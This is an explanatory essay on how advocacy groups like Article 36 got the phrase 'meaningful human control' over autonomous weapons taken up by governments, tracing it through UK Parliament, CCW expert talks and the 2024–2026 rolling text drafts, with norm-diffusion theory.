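# How advocacy groups get technical safety concepts adopted by governments

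## What counts as a government adopting a concept?

Advocacy groups are non-governmental organisations that try to change law or policy. Many are small and specialised, and they can offer governments vocabulary. A group describes a problem or a standard in a short technical phrase, officials begin to use it, and occasionally the phrase ends up in a treaty draft, a defence ministry's rules or a statute. In 2013, the British group Article 36 called for "meaningful human control" over each individual attack with an autonomous weapon system, a weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Governments have argued over that phrase and similar ones at the United Nations ever since. More recently, terms from AI safety, such as "responsible scaling policy" and "loss of control", have moved into company commitments and law.

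In political science, a norm entrepreneur is a person or group that promotes a new standard of behaviour before states accept it. Judging whether one has succeeded is difficult because "adopt" can describe both a minister repeating a phrase in a speech and an army changing how its crews fire a weapon.

### Where the talks take place

Governments adopted the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in 1980 to deal with weapons that cause needless suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its main text contains general provisions, and its five protocols cover particular kinds of weapon. The convention has 128 parties, including all the major military powers, as the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch stressed at *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a 2025 briefing in New York. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text that all the others want.

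The Group of Governmental Experts, a CCW body open to every party, has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017, and in den Bosch was its chair when he gave his briefing. The group's mandate from 2023 was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be a treaty protocol or something weaker. The chair's successive drafts of those elements are called the "rolling text".

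The convention is based on international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which gives anyone who plans or carries out an attack three duties. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants and aim only at military targets. They must not attack if the harm they expect to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. They must also take precautions, such as checking the target and calling off the attack if the facts change. These duties require judgement about a particular place and moment, which is why much of the dispute over autonomous weapons is about what a person still has to know and decide when a machine picks the target.

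### How a group gets a hearing

Only states take decisions in these talks. The Group of Governmental Experts admits states outside the convention, international organisations and non-governmental organisations as observers, according to Digital Watch's online history of the talks, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Observers can attend, submit papers and, as a rule, speak.

Much of the useful work happens outside the formal sessions. Groups write briefing papers short enough for a delegate to read before a session, and a small foreign ministry may have little other technical advice. They also hold side events, typically panels in the same building between sessions, where diplomats can question engineers and military lawyers without committing their governments to anything. Most importantly, they build relationships with friendly delegations, because an observer's wording has little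 standing until a state takes it up. Under its 2023 mandate, the Group was to take account of "proposals presented by High Contracting Parties", the states that have joined the convention, and the mandate listed no other source of proposals. So an advocacy group normally needs a diplomat to include its phrase in a national statement or in a working paper under the country's name.

This access is fragile. The parties have to confirm their rules of procedure by consensus when they meet, and in November 2023 Russia used that moment to argue that observers should speak only in informal mode (Varella and Acheson, 2023, *CCW Operates in the Dark for Lowest Common Denominator Outcomes*). Under the more detailed terms it set out a year later, non-governmental bodies could attend plenary meetings, submit documents and make one informal statement each, after the states had finished their own discussion.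 Russia said that the rule on observers was vague and that some observers had politicised their statements (Reaching Critical Will, *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 4*). Another quarrel over observer rights disrupted the opening of the convention's review conference on 16 November 2026 (Arete News, 2026, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*). In den Bosch's briefing, by contrast, credited observers as well as the parties for the Group's progress.

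Groups that make no progress in Geneva can turn to the UN General Assembly, which can pass resolutions by majority. One such resolution opened informal talks in New York to observers and to states outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots welcomed it partly because the Geneva talks had left out human rights and the ethics of weapons that target people.

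### Levels of adoption

Governments adopt a concept most easily in speech. Halfway through the November 2026 review conference, 98 states supported a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The next level is national policy. A 2012 US Department of Defense directive, for example, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Governments may also agree on a concept in a non-binding international text. In 2019, the CCW's parties endorsed guiding principles on autonomous weapons, one of which keeps humans responsible for decisions to use them.

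Binding law, whether treaty or statute, is a further level. The 1997 Ottawa treaty obliges its member states to give up anti-personnel land mines. The last level is practice. For example, after the first Geneva Convention of 1864 gave medical staff in war neutral status, the International Committee of the Red Cross helped states teach the rule to their soldiers, gathered information on violations and publicised them, as Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) recount in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*.

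A phrase can get stuck between any two of these stages because different people have to act at each, and each stage demands more than the last. A diplomat can praise human control in a speech without asking anyone to buy, scrap or redesign a weapon. A defence ministry that writes the same words into policy has to work within them. An international text needs the consent of other governments, and a treaty usually needs ratification at home as well. Putting the concept into practice takes training, money and someone to check that it is followed.

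The 2026 review conference did not get from speech to binding law. A clear majority backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. But by the final morning, Russian objections had changed "negotiate" to "elaborate" and removed the words "prohibitions and restrictions", according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). The resulting mandate was for "an instrument" of unsettled legal status. Løvold, who writes for a group that favours a treaty, blames the consensus rule. The year before, In den Bosch had defended the rule, arguing that a quick agreement with little support among the militarily significant states would be worth less than a slower one that everybody supported.

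Negotiators often get past an obstacle of this kind by adding a qualifier, such as "appropriate" or "where feasible", that lets whoever must carry out a duty decide how strict it is. The American directive has one. A phrase with a qualifier may move up a level yet demand less than it did before, so the exact wording at each level is worth recording along with the level itself.

States do not always take the levels in order. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that women's suffrage spread across dozens of countries before any worldwide organisation had written it into its rules. A state's explanations can also be evidence that a norm exists, even when its conduct goes against the norm. In the late 1990s the United States kept its land mines in South Korea and took care to explain why. Finnemore and Sikkink read those explanations as a sign that American officials recognised the emerging norm against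 mines, since without it they would have had nothing to justify.

### What scholars expect of a phrase that spreads

Finnemore and Sikkink define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, and they describe a life cycle of three stages. In the first, emergence, norm entrepreneurs try to persuade governments, often by giving an issue a new name. For example, campaigners made little progress against "female circumcision" under that name, which likened the practice to an accepted operation on boys. The name "female genital mutilation" broke that association. If the entrepreneurs persuade enough states, the norm reaches a tipping point and a cascade follows, in which governments join because others have, out of a wish for legitimacy, conformity or esteem. In the final stage, internalisation, people stop debating the norm, just as few now ask whether armies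 should spare medics.

The evidence for a tipping point comes from counts of states. Campaigners for women's suffrage took from 1848 to 1930 to win over twenty countries, and about forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years. Sixty states backed a ban on land mines by May 1997, and by Finnemore and Sikkink's count 124 signed the Ottawa treaty that December. From such cases they infer that a norm rarely tips before about a third of states accept it. They add that some states matter more than others, especially "critical" states without which the norm cannot achieve its purpose, such as those that produce the weapon being banned. They also cite other scholars' finding that clear, specific norms do better than ambiguous, complex ones.

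If the theory is right, a phrase like "meaningful human control" should spread slowly until about a third of states accept it and quickly after that, and sharper wording should do better. The 98 states that spoke for a treaty in November 2026 are about half the membership of the United Nations, yet no treaty followed. This counts against the theory but doesn't refute it, because speaking for a treaty is a weaker act than accepting a norm, and the opponents included major military powers, which are critical states by almost any definition. Finnemore and Sikkink admit that nobody can specify in advance where a tipping point lies, so the idea is easier to apply to a finished campaign than to a current one. Margarita Petrova argues that non-governmental groups and leading states set off cascades on land mines and cluster munitions against the opposition of the United States, Russia and China,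 and that the opposition itself could help a norm take off. But in both cases the campaigners' allies had moved the treaty negotiations out of the CCW and away from its consensus rule.

Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink's 1998 book *Activists beyond Borders* describes transnational advocacy networks, which link activists in different countries who share values and exchange information. These networks typically use a tactic the book calls the boomerang. When a government blocks local activists, they turn to international organisations, which rally foreign governments or international institutions to press that government from outside (E-International Relations, *From Transnational to Transcalar*). The political scientist Charli Carpenter has shown that a few large organisations within such networks act as gatekeepers and decide which causes get a campaign.

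Keck and Sikkink also argued that the causes that spread best across cultures involve either legal equality or bodily harm to vulnerable people, especially where the chain from cause to injury is short. Finnemore and Sikkink use this to explain why campaigns against slavery and for women's votes succeeded while the temperance movement, which many of the same people ran, never reached a tipping point. Land mines fit the pattern well, because a photograph of an injured child is enough to make the case against them. "Human control" fits it badly, because it describes a relation between an operator and a machine, and the harm from its absence is hard to photograph. If Keck and Sikkink are right, governments should be more likely to adopt technical phrases that campaigners tie to identifiable victims, and less likely to adopt phrases about risks that lie mostly in the future.

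The sociology of science suggests a different expectation. *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989) describes a zoology museum at Berkeley, founded in 1908. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted evidence about evolution and habitat, but he depended on amateur collectors, university administrators and hired hands, who had other reasons for taking part. The museum flourished even though they never agreed on what the work was for.

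Star and Griesemer gave two reasons. The first was boundary objects, which several groups can use for their own purposes and still recognise as the same thing. One example was a map of California. Everyone shared the outline, but collectors filled it with roads and campsites while biologists filled it with ecological zones. Star and Griesemer describe such objects as "weakly structured in common use" and strongly structured when a single group uses them. The second reason was standard methods. Grinnell wrote exacting instructions for collecting and labelling specimens, and anyone who followed them produced usable data whatever their motives.

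This suggests that a phrase spreads in diplomacy because it is loose. Delegations with opposed aims can all endorse it, each with its own meaning in mind, but they run into difficulty when somebody has to write down which meaning counts. This is nearly the opposite of what Finnemore and Sikkink report about clear and specific norms, though both may be true if looseness helps a phrase in speeches but hinders it in law. The museum is an imperfect model, since its participants wanted the collection to grow and some governments at the CCW want no treaty at all. Still, the chair's 2025 briefing fits it closely. The chair, den Bosch, said everybody in the Group seemed to agree that weapons need some level of human involvement or judgement. He then asked whether an operator taking a device out of its box before use would count, and answered "probably not". The Group had not yet settled what level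 is enough.

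## Where did "meaningful human control" come from, and how did it reach governments?

How much human involvement is enough, the question that in den Bosch left open in 2025, goes back to an exchange in Britain's House of Lords on 26 March 2013. Lord Harris of Haringey asked about the government's policy on autonomous weapon systems. Lord Astor of Hever, a junior defence minister, replied that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and no current intention of developing any. A few naval defences could run in an automatic mode, he said, but naval personnel would always set the parameters. Lord West of Spithead, a former head of the Royal Navy, found this confusing. He saw considerable merit in autonomous defences against missiles and torpedoes, and asked whether Britain had stopped developing them.

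Astor answered that an automatic system, like a car's gearbox, reacts to a few stimuli in the same way each time, but a fully autonomous system would make high-level decisions from complex input and might be hard to predict. He then promised that "the operation of weapons systems will always—always—be under human control" (Hansard's official record, *Armed Forces*, 2013).

Article 36 is named after the article of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that requires states to check whether new weapons are lawful. In its five-page paper *Killer Robots* (April 2013), the group welcomed Astor's promise, quoted it with a single "always", and set it beside the Ministry of Defence's own doctrine.

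The ministry's 2011 doctrine note on unmanned systems described an unmanned aircraft that would search an area for a type of target and report what it found to a supervisor, who would decide whether to attack. Letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensors, without asking anyone, would then be "only a small technical step" and "entirely legal", provided that the controlling system had properly assessed the principles of international humanitarian law. The note acknowledged that this would be difficult, because distinction and proportionality call for sophisticated judgement. A machine would probably need some form of artificial intelligence to manage it, which the ministry expected to be available in less than fifteen years. So the minister had ruled out in Parliament something that his own ministry's doctrine considered lawful.

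Taken literally, the promise excluded almost nothing, because a person always sets some parameters for an autonomous weapon's mission, as Astor's naval personnel did for the ship defences. Article 36 argued that setting parameters "alone is clearly not sufficient human control". The group also pointed to Britain's legal reviews of new weapons. If a weapon needs human involvement to pass, the reviewers must know what counts as involvement, and the government had published no such standard.

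Alistair Burt, a Foreign Office minister, had said that existing law was sufficient and that Britain had no plans to call for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Article 36 replied that if Britain believed existing law ruled out these weapons, it should support a treaty to make that explicit, and if Britain believed the law allowed them, that was a further reason for a new rule.

The group also disputed that software could "solve" proportionality. No formula fixes how much expected harm to civilians outweighs a given military gain. Commanders decide case by case, other people criticise or defend their decisions, and the law develops from these arguments. Article 36 held that such rules have force because people could break them and choose to comply, so moving the decision into software would change the nature of the law. This may not persuade readers who care mainly about casualties, since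 it would apply even if the software killed fewer civilians. Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, recorded the same month that some commentators expect fewer civilian deaths. They think rejecting the technology outright could mean failing to protect life.

### The three requirements and the individual attack

Article 36 asked the government to "commit to, and elaborate, meaningful human control over individual attacks". It gave an initial list of three conditions that it described as necessary, and left room for more. First, the operator and those who plan an attack need to know about the target area, why the system has suggested a particular object as a target, the purpose of the mission, and what the weapon will do there, both immediately and later. Second, a human operator has to take a positive action to start the attack.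 Third, those who assess the information and carry out the attack are accountable for the outcome.

The words "over individual attacks" are important. A single attack may involve several targets, but Article 36 argued that control stops being meaningful once a system carries out multiple attacks that each need timely thought about the target, the setting and the likely effects. A commander who approves a strike on a column of tanks in one valley this afternoon is making one judgement about several vehicles, in circumstances the commander can know. If the same commander releases an aircraft to hunt for tanks across a province for a week, the commander has started the attacks and will be accountable for the results, but nobody has considered the circumstances of most of the strikes.

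Article 36 set out the legal reasoning more fully in an April 2016 background paper, *Key elements of meaningful human control*. The 1977 protocol addresses its rules on precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Those people must judge a specific target in the circumstances at the time, so human legal judgement applies to each individual attack.

Article 36 feared that autonomy would stretch what counts as a single "attack". If an attack could cover a whole operation, a commander might approve it on its expected overall balance of civilian harm and military advantage, even though it contained strikes that would each be unlawful on their own. The written law would stay the same, but each increase in a weapon's range or endurance would make the commander's judgement slightly vaguer. This argument is stronger than the one about moral agency because it does not depend on what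 machines can or can't do. Its weakness is that somebody has to say where one attack ends. The group accepted that an attack must have some boundary in space, time or concept, but gave no figures.

### What the group had to work with

The term "human control" was in use before Article 36 adopted it. In September 2009 four academics, Jürgen Altmann, Peter Asaro, Noel Sharkey and Rob Sparrow, founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) in Sheffield and called for a ban on armed autonomous systems. The website that carries ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009) also carries the Berlin Statement, which participants in an expert workshop endorsed by majority vote in October 2010. They warned of "the loss of human control" over security, lethal force and the conduct of war. They wrote that at least one human being must be personally responsible and legally accountable for any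 decision on the use of force, with exceptions where automation was long customary or needed against immediate threats to life. Twenty-one participants signed the statement. Not everyone at the workshop agreed with the text, and some could not vote because of their institutional affiliations.

Article 36's accountability requirement closely resembles this clause, unsurprisingly, since members of its staff belonged to ICRAC. Article 36 had also made its own call for a ban in spring 2012, the first by a non-governmental organisation, according to the political science blog Duck of Minerva.

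Human Rights Watch, a much larger organisation, joined in on 19 November 2012, when it published *Losing Humanity* with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. Announcing the report, Steve Goose, head of the arms division at Human Rights Watch, called human control of robotic warfare "essential to minimizing civilian deaths and injuries" (Human Rights Watch, 2012).

Two days later the US Department of Defense issued directive 3000.09, which Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) described as the first policy on fully autonomous weapons from any country. The directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), sets "appropriate levels of human judgment" as the standard for designers. That phrase is about five months older than "meaningful human control". Campaigners later treated it as the weaker of the two, and the wording partly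 supports them, because the department decides what is appropriate and the design only has to allow judgement.

The rest of the directive is much more specific than the promise in the House of Lords. Weapons must pass realistic testing, and their controls must be easy for trained operators to understand. A system that cannot finish an engagement in the time the commander intended must stop or ask for human input. Officers may use human-supervised autonomous weapons to defend manned bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attack, but not to select people as targets. Most proposals outside the listed categories need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the weapon enters service, although the deputy secretary may waive much of this review in an urgent military need. The directive's glossary also uses the campaigners' term, classing certain weapons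 as semi-autonomous only if "human control is retained" over the choice of individual targets or specific target groups.

Later writers on both sides of the argument credited Article 36 with the phrase "meaningful human control". *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, listed earlier uses of "human control" and named Article 36 as the source of the longer term. Horowitz and Scharre (2015) also credited Article 36 in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. But most of the components were already in circulation. ICRAC, Human Rights Watch and a British minister had all spoken of human control, the Berlin Statement had the accountability clause, and the need for information follows from the law on precautions.

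Article 36 added a threshold ("meaningful") and a unit to apply it to ("individual attacks"). It also made human conduct the test. This mattered in practice because every army already has some way of controlling its weapons, while defining autonomous weapons requires governments to agree on technology that mostly does not exist yet. Article 36 made this argument itself, noting that only a few states might ever have access to the most advanced systems.

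### From Westminster to Geneva

The phrase soon reached its first international audience. In April 2013 a coalition of non-governmental organisations, coordinated by Human Rights Watch, launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Article 36 was a founder and sat on its steering committee. In a report dated 9 April, Christof Heyns, a South African law professor and the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked states to impose national moratoria on aspects of the technology and called for a high-level panel to work out an international policy.

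One passage in Heyns's report resembled Article 36's argument. Engineers describe a person who monitors an autonomous system and can override it as "on the loop". Heyns pointed out that robots often make decisions in nanoseconds, using information the supervisor may be unable to see. The supervisor may therefore be unable to override them in practice, and is then effectively out of the loop.

States first discussed the subject in an international forum on 30 May 2013, when Heyns presented his report to the UN Human Rights Council (Article 36, *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*). The campaign had not yet settled on its wording. Its statement to the Council opposed weapons that would fire "without meaningful human supervision or control" (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, *Consensus*). Supervision is a looser requirement than control, as Heyns's example shows.

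On 17 June 2013, Burt repeated Astor's promise in the House of Commons (Hansard, *Lethal Autonomous Robotics*, 2013). Two ministers had now committed Britain to human control, but neither had said what it meant.

In November 2013, 117 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to hold a meeting of experts on autonomous weapons the following May, according to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*. Article 36 wrote briefing papers for delegates at both the November session and the May meeting. Delegations from 87 countries came to Geneva on 13 May 2014. Article 36 suggested in its opening statement that they concentrate on human control over individual attacks, and Maya Brehm explained the approach at a lunchtime event the next day. Charli Carpenter, the scholar of gatekeepers, was also in Article 36's delegation and presented a poll of 1,000 Americans in which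 55 per cent opposed autonomous weapons.

Article 36's own paper, *Autonomous weapons, meaningful human control and the CCW*, reports that Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland spoke strongly for human control over individual attacks. The chair noted in his draft report that many interventions had described the notion of meaningful human control as potentially useful, and that other delegations thought it needed further study.

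Reaching Critical Will's *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda* went further and called it "the primary point of common ground" at the meeting. Reaching Critical Will is a disarmament group that sympathises with the campaign, so the chair's wording is the safer guide. Still, the phrase had moved from a British policy paper into the record of an intergovernmental meeting in thirteen months. It helped that delegates agreed on little else. France and the United States thought it too early to formulate a definition, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), but delegates could discuss human control without one.

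### Control over what?

UNIDIR published its paper later in 2014, after a workshop that included Richard Moyes of Article 36. The Netherlands and Switzerland funded the project. The institute found the idea "intuitively appealing even if the concept is not precisely defined". It thought the lack of a definition might not matter much, since the law of war doesn't define "unnecessary suffering" either. It was more worried that people were repeating "meaningful human control" without "over individual attacks", so listeners could take it to mean control over the weapon system, over the "critical functions" of finding and attacking targets, or over each attack.

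The choice matters because a government could claim control over a weapon system it has tested well and whose behavior it can predict, even if nobody approves a given strike. UNIDIR reported that some people held this view, which left several hard cases open, including a weapon that loses its radio link and a fight between equally advanced armies that moves too fast for anyone to intervene. A norm might also cover weapons that had caused little concern, such as the American Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome, which have highly automatic functions.

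By November 2014 states were also varying the adjective, speaking of meaningful, adequate or sufficient control and sometimes of judgement instead, as Article 36 noted at the convention's annual meeting in its *Remarks on autonomous weapons systems at CCW, 13 Nov 2014* (2014). Britain gave its first official reaction to "meaningful human control" four days later. In a written answer, Hansard's *Autonomous Weapons* (2014), Astor called it "an emergent concept". He said Britain was "mindful of and working to define" it with "interested parties", which Article 36 quoted in the title of *UK "mindful of and working to define" meaningful human control*. Astor also said that in British practice a human assessed every target and authorised every weapon release, and that people found the targets in all but a very few cases. If that is accurate, British forces already came close to meeting Article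 36's standard, and the government was hesitating to make a promise about the future.

In March 2015, Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a clear definition, "meaningful human control" risked becoming "an empty platitude" that only shifted the debate to the meaning of "meaningful". They also identified a disagreement among its supporters that the phrase had obscured. Some regarded it as a principle for designing and using weapons to comply with existing law. Others saw it as a new rule of war on a par with proportionality, under which a weapon could be illegal even if it complied with every existing rule.

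Horowitz and Scharre proposed three components of meaningful human control. Operators should make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons. They should know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to be sure that the action is lawful. The weapon should be well designed and tested, and the operators properly trained. The first two components are close to Article 36's, while the third looks more like the Pentagon directive. Unlike Article 36, Horowitz and Scharre did not use the individual attack as the unit of control. They wanted any definition to fit weapons already in use. In their view, a pilot who fires beyond visual range has meaningful control despite relying entirely on sensors and computers.

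Even allies of Article 36 did not always agree on what humans should control. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum to delegates from Human Rights Watch and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic (IHRC), first uses the term to mean control over a weapon's critical functions. A few lines later, it states that humans should control "individual attacks, not simply overall operations".

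### Counting the states

The same memorandum has the best dated count. At least nine states referred to human control at the 2014 expert meeting, and at least 27 did at the second, in April 2015. The 28 states that did so across both years included Germany, France, India, Israel, Japan and South Korea, but not Britain, the United States, Russia or China.

Human Rights Watch and IHRC counted statements about human control in any wording, whether the speaker called it meaningful, appropriate or effective, so the number that used Article 36's exact phrase is probably lower. About a dozen states said outright that control was necessary, but the count also includes others that only wanted to explore the concept. It misses some statements because it covers only those posted on the UN's website. Croatia, for instance, is absent from the 2014 list, although Article 36 heard it speak strongly for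 human control that May.

At face value, the count tripled in a year to 28 states. That is just under a quarter of the 117 that had agreed to hold the talks, below the one-third share at which Finnemore and Sikkink expect a norm to reach its tipping point. By November 2015, only nine states had called for a ban.

Some states supported the idea on moral grounds. Germany called it "indispensable to maintain human control" over the decision to kill, and Denmark wanted all use of force to remain under meaningful human control. Chile preferred the term "significant" control and called it an ethical imperative. South Korea raised more practical concerns, such as malfunction and a gap in accountability.

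Outside Geneva, the phrase entered legal interpretation. In November 2015 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights issued a general comment on the right to life, which stated that any machine autonomy in selecting human targets or using force "should be subject to meaningful human control". Heyns had hoped in 2014 to set out the elements of the term in his next UN report, according to *Prof Christof Heyns placed the issue of autonomous weapon systems*, a page from ICLA, his institute in Pretoria. In February 2016 he and another special rapporteur recommended, in a report on policing assemblies, that states prohibit autonomous weapons "that require no meaningful human control". General comments and rapporteurs' reports do not bind governments as a treaty does, but they influence how lawyers read binding treaties, and both of these documents used Article 36's phrase.

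### Defending the adjective

Article 36's 2016 paper was partly a reply to the complaint that "meaningful human control" was vague. The group started from the premises that almost everyone finds it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control, and that a person who presses a fire button whenever a computer prompts, without understanding why, does not really have control. It concluded that some human control is necessary and has to be substantial, and used "meaningful" simply as a name for that threshold.

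Article 36 conceded that "appropriate" or "sufficient" would also do, since either would be just as vague as "meaningful" until governments worked out the content. The group preferred "meaningful" because the word is general, whereas "appropriate" depends on the context and "effective" on the outcome. It suspected that some objections came from diplomats' unease about language that states had not produced themselves.

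Meaningful human control now had four elements. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent to its users. Users should have accurate information on the desired outcome, the technology and the setting. Human judgement and action should be timely, with the possibility of intervening later. And a framework of accountability should include the people who make and maintain the system as well as the commander. The last three elements develop the 2013 list. The first is new and moves towards the emphasis on design that Horowitz and Scharre had added the year before.

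The paper's most usable point was that, in any given environment, users have less control over a weapon the larger the area it covers and the longer it operates, because they can know less about what it will meet. This turns part of a philosophical question into limits a negotiator could write. The environment also matters. A large area at sea may allow more control than a small one in a city, because the sea is simpler.

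The group also wrote that it had always presented the phrase as a way to structure debate, never as a conclusion. That is hard to reconcile with the 2013 paper, where the group wanted a requirement for meaningful human control written into national and international law. By 2016 the more modest reading was also more diplomatic, since states had received the phrase with "varying degrees of openness", according to Article 36's *Human control and autonomous weapons*.

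The 2016 work had a new funder, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced technology. It had awarded a grant to Arizona State University in partnership with Article 36, and Moyes developed the ideas with the university's Heather Roff. The institute had already helped to spread the phrase through an open letter by AI and robotics researchers in July 2015, which more than 3,100 experts had signed by the following March. But the phrase had appeared in the chair's report a year before the letter, so the AI safety money paid for developing a concept that arms-control campaigners had already brought to governments.

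### Governments find their own words

In these years, Britain's Ministry of Defence defined an autonomous weapon as one "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction", which no foreseeable machine could do. Britain could therefore promise never to acquire such weapons without giving anything up. A House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence asked the ministry to bring its definition into line with the rest of the world's.

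In 2018 the ministry published a concept note that treated autonomy as a matter of degree, to be balanced against direct human control. In *Shifting definitions* (2018), Article 36 welcomed this as a subtle shift and credited pressure from members of parliament and campaigners. It also saw a consensus emerging that year that the Geneva talks should focus mainly on what form of human control is necessary.

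The convention's parties agreed on a subject but not on the phrase "meaningful human control", which does not appear in the guiding principles they endorsed in November 2019. The principle on human responsibility is based on the idea that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. Control appears only in a reference to a responsible chain of human command and control. Accountability, one of Article 36's three requirements, therefore got into an agreed international text. It was the least disputed of the three, and a state can satisfy it by naming a commander who answers for whatever the weapon does, without slowing the weapon down or limiting where it goes. The other two requirements, information and positive action, would have affected design and tactics, and the principles do not require either for each attack.

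The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had long argued that the degree of human control, rather than technical sophistication, should be "the yardstick". In May 2021 its president, Peter Maurer, presented a new position to governments at an online briefing, and the organisation called for legally binding rules. It described its concern as the loss of "human control and judgement", combining the campaigners' word, "control", with the American one, "judgement". Because the ICRC is the guardian of international humanitarian law and does not campaign in the ordinary sense, many governments could cite it more comfortably than they could cite Article 36.

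Britain finally wrote its own formula into policy in 2022, in an annex on autonomous weapons that accompanied its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy. The annex described as unacceptable any systems that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". The British members of the Stop Killer Robots campaign responded in *New UK position on autonomous weapons*, published on the website of the United Nations Association's British branch (UNA-UK). They were glad that the government recognised a line, accepted that ethics as well as law should help to draw it, and had dropped the definition about higher-level intent. But they found no indication of how anyone would assess human involvement, and objected that the phrase "could mean almost anything". The policy did not mention limits on how long or over how wide an area a system may operate, require users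 to understand what triggers the weapon, or address whether machines may fire on people.

The 2022 text was weaker than Astor's sentence of 2013, with "control" replaced by "involvement" and "always" by "context-appropriate". UNA-UK and several other organisations had written to the foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, urging public support for "meaningful human control" by name. Article 36 had also warned in 2016 that "appropriate" ties the standard to the context, which the government's wording did explicitly. Although the standard was looser, Britain had reached a higher level of adoption, because the 2022 text was written policy and Astor's sentence was a remark in a debate. The policy also came with a commitment that human authority, responsibility and accountability would always be present when force is used.

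The US Department of Defense kept its phrase about human judgement when it updated directive 3000.09 in January 2023. In the same year, a House of Lords committee on AI in weapons was still asking its witnesses "what is meant by meaningful human control of machines", according to the UK Parliament transcript. One member compared the problem to following a satnav against one's better judgement, which is the same problem as the button-pressing case in Article 36's 2016 paper. By then the Group of Governmental Experts had its new mandate, and the argument over wording moved into the drafts of 2024 to 2026.

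### Nuclear weapons and military AI

The idea's most senior endorsement came in nuclear policy, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. Neither statement is a treaty or includes the word "meaningful".

There is little basis for crediting Article 36 with this. People worried about automated launch long before the group existed, and nothing in the record connects its papers to the Lima meeting. A decision to use nuclear weapons is rare, and a head of state normally makes it, so the two governments could say in a few words what humans should control without giving up a weapon or a tactic. An army that fires thousands of guided munitions a month would have to give up more to make a similar commitment.

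Broader declarations on military AI have stayed closer to the Pentagon's language. The United States launched a political declaration on responsible military use in February 2023, and the first version repeated "appropriate levels of human judgment". About sixty states endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in September 2024, which called for "appropriate human involvement" in military AI and for human control in nuclear decisions. Both documents are voluntary. They cover far more than weapons, from logistics to intelligence analysis, and a standard for individual attacks would not fit most of these uses. In July 2026 Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, reported that recent UN discussions had added another forum for military uses of AI, so diplomats now argue over "control", "judgement" and "involvement" in several places.

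## What happened to the phrase when governments negotiated the text?

By 2024 governments had "control", "judgement" and "involvement" to choose from, and several adjectives to put in front of them. The chair of the Group of Governmental Experts, In den Bosch, presented its first rolling text at the second session that year, based on what states had proposed at the first. The Group met formally for only ten days a year, so much of the drafting happened between sessions, when he consulted delegations informally and issued new versions. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists versions from 26 November 2024 and from March, May and September 2025. Two more followed, on 18 December 2025 and 5 June 2026. Advocacy groups could follow the changes. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*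 that the chair took observers through the latest revisions in an online consultation on 28 January 2026.

His formula was "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The Red Cross had paired "judgement" and "control" in 2021, and Britain had used "context-appropriate" to describe "human involvement" in 2022. "Meaningful" stayed in speeches and in the papers of non-governmental groups. On 1 September 2026, during the Group's last session, the Korean peace group PEACEMOMO and the Friedrich Ebert Foundation held a lunchtime event with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title, according to the programme published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026).

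| Text | Key words | Who must do what | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36, April 2013 | "meaningful human control over individual attacks" | Planners and operators know the target area and the weapon's effects, an operator starts the attack, and people answer for the outcome | A duty the group wanted in national and international law |
| Rolling text, November 2024 | "context-appropriate human judgement and control" | States keep such judgement and control over autonomous weapons | Its absence was a ground for a ban |
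| Rolling text, December 2025 | The same | States ensure it through five kinds of measure | "Needed" and "should"; no ban depends on it |
| Chair's proposal, start of September 2026 | "control and human judgement" | People exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determine that the use will be lawful | "Needed", with a list of measures of unsettled status |
| Report adopted on 4 September 2026 | "control and human judgement" | People exercise it in ways the report specifies, with a list of measures | Required for complying with existing law; no ban depends on it |

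### From a ban to a recommendation

The phrase had its greatest legal weight in the draft of late 2024, which treated a lack of human judgement and control as a reason to prohibit a weapon. The version of 18 December 2025, *Rolling text* (2025) by the GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), also contains prohibitions, but none of them mentions human control.

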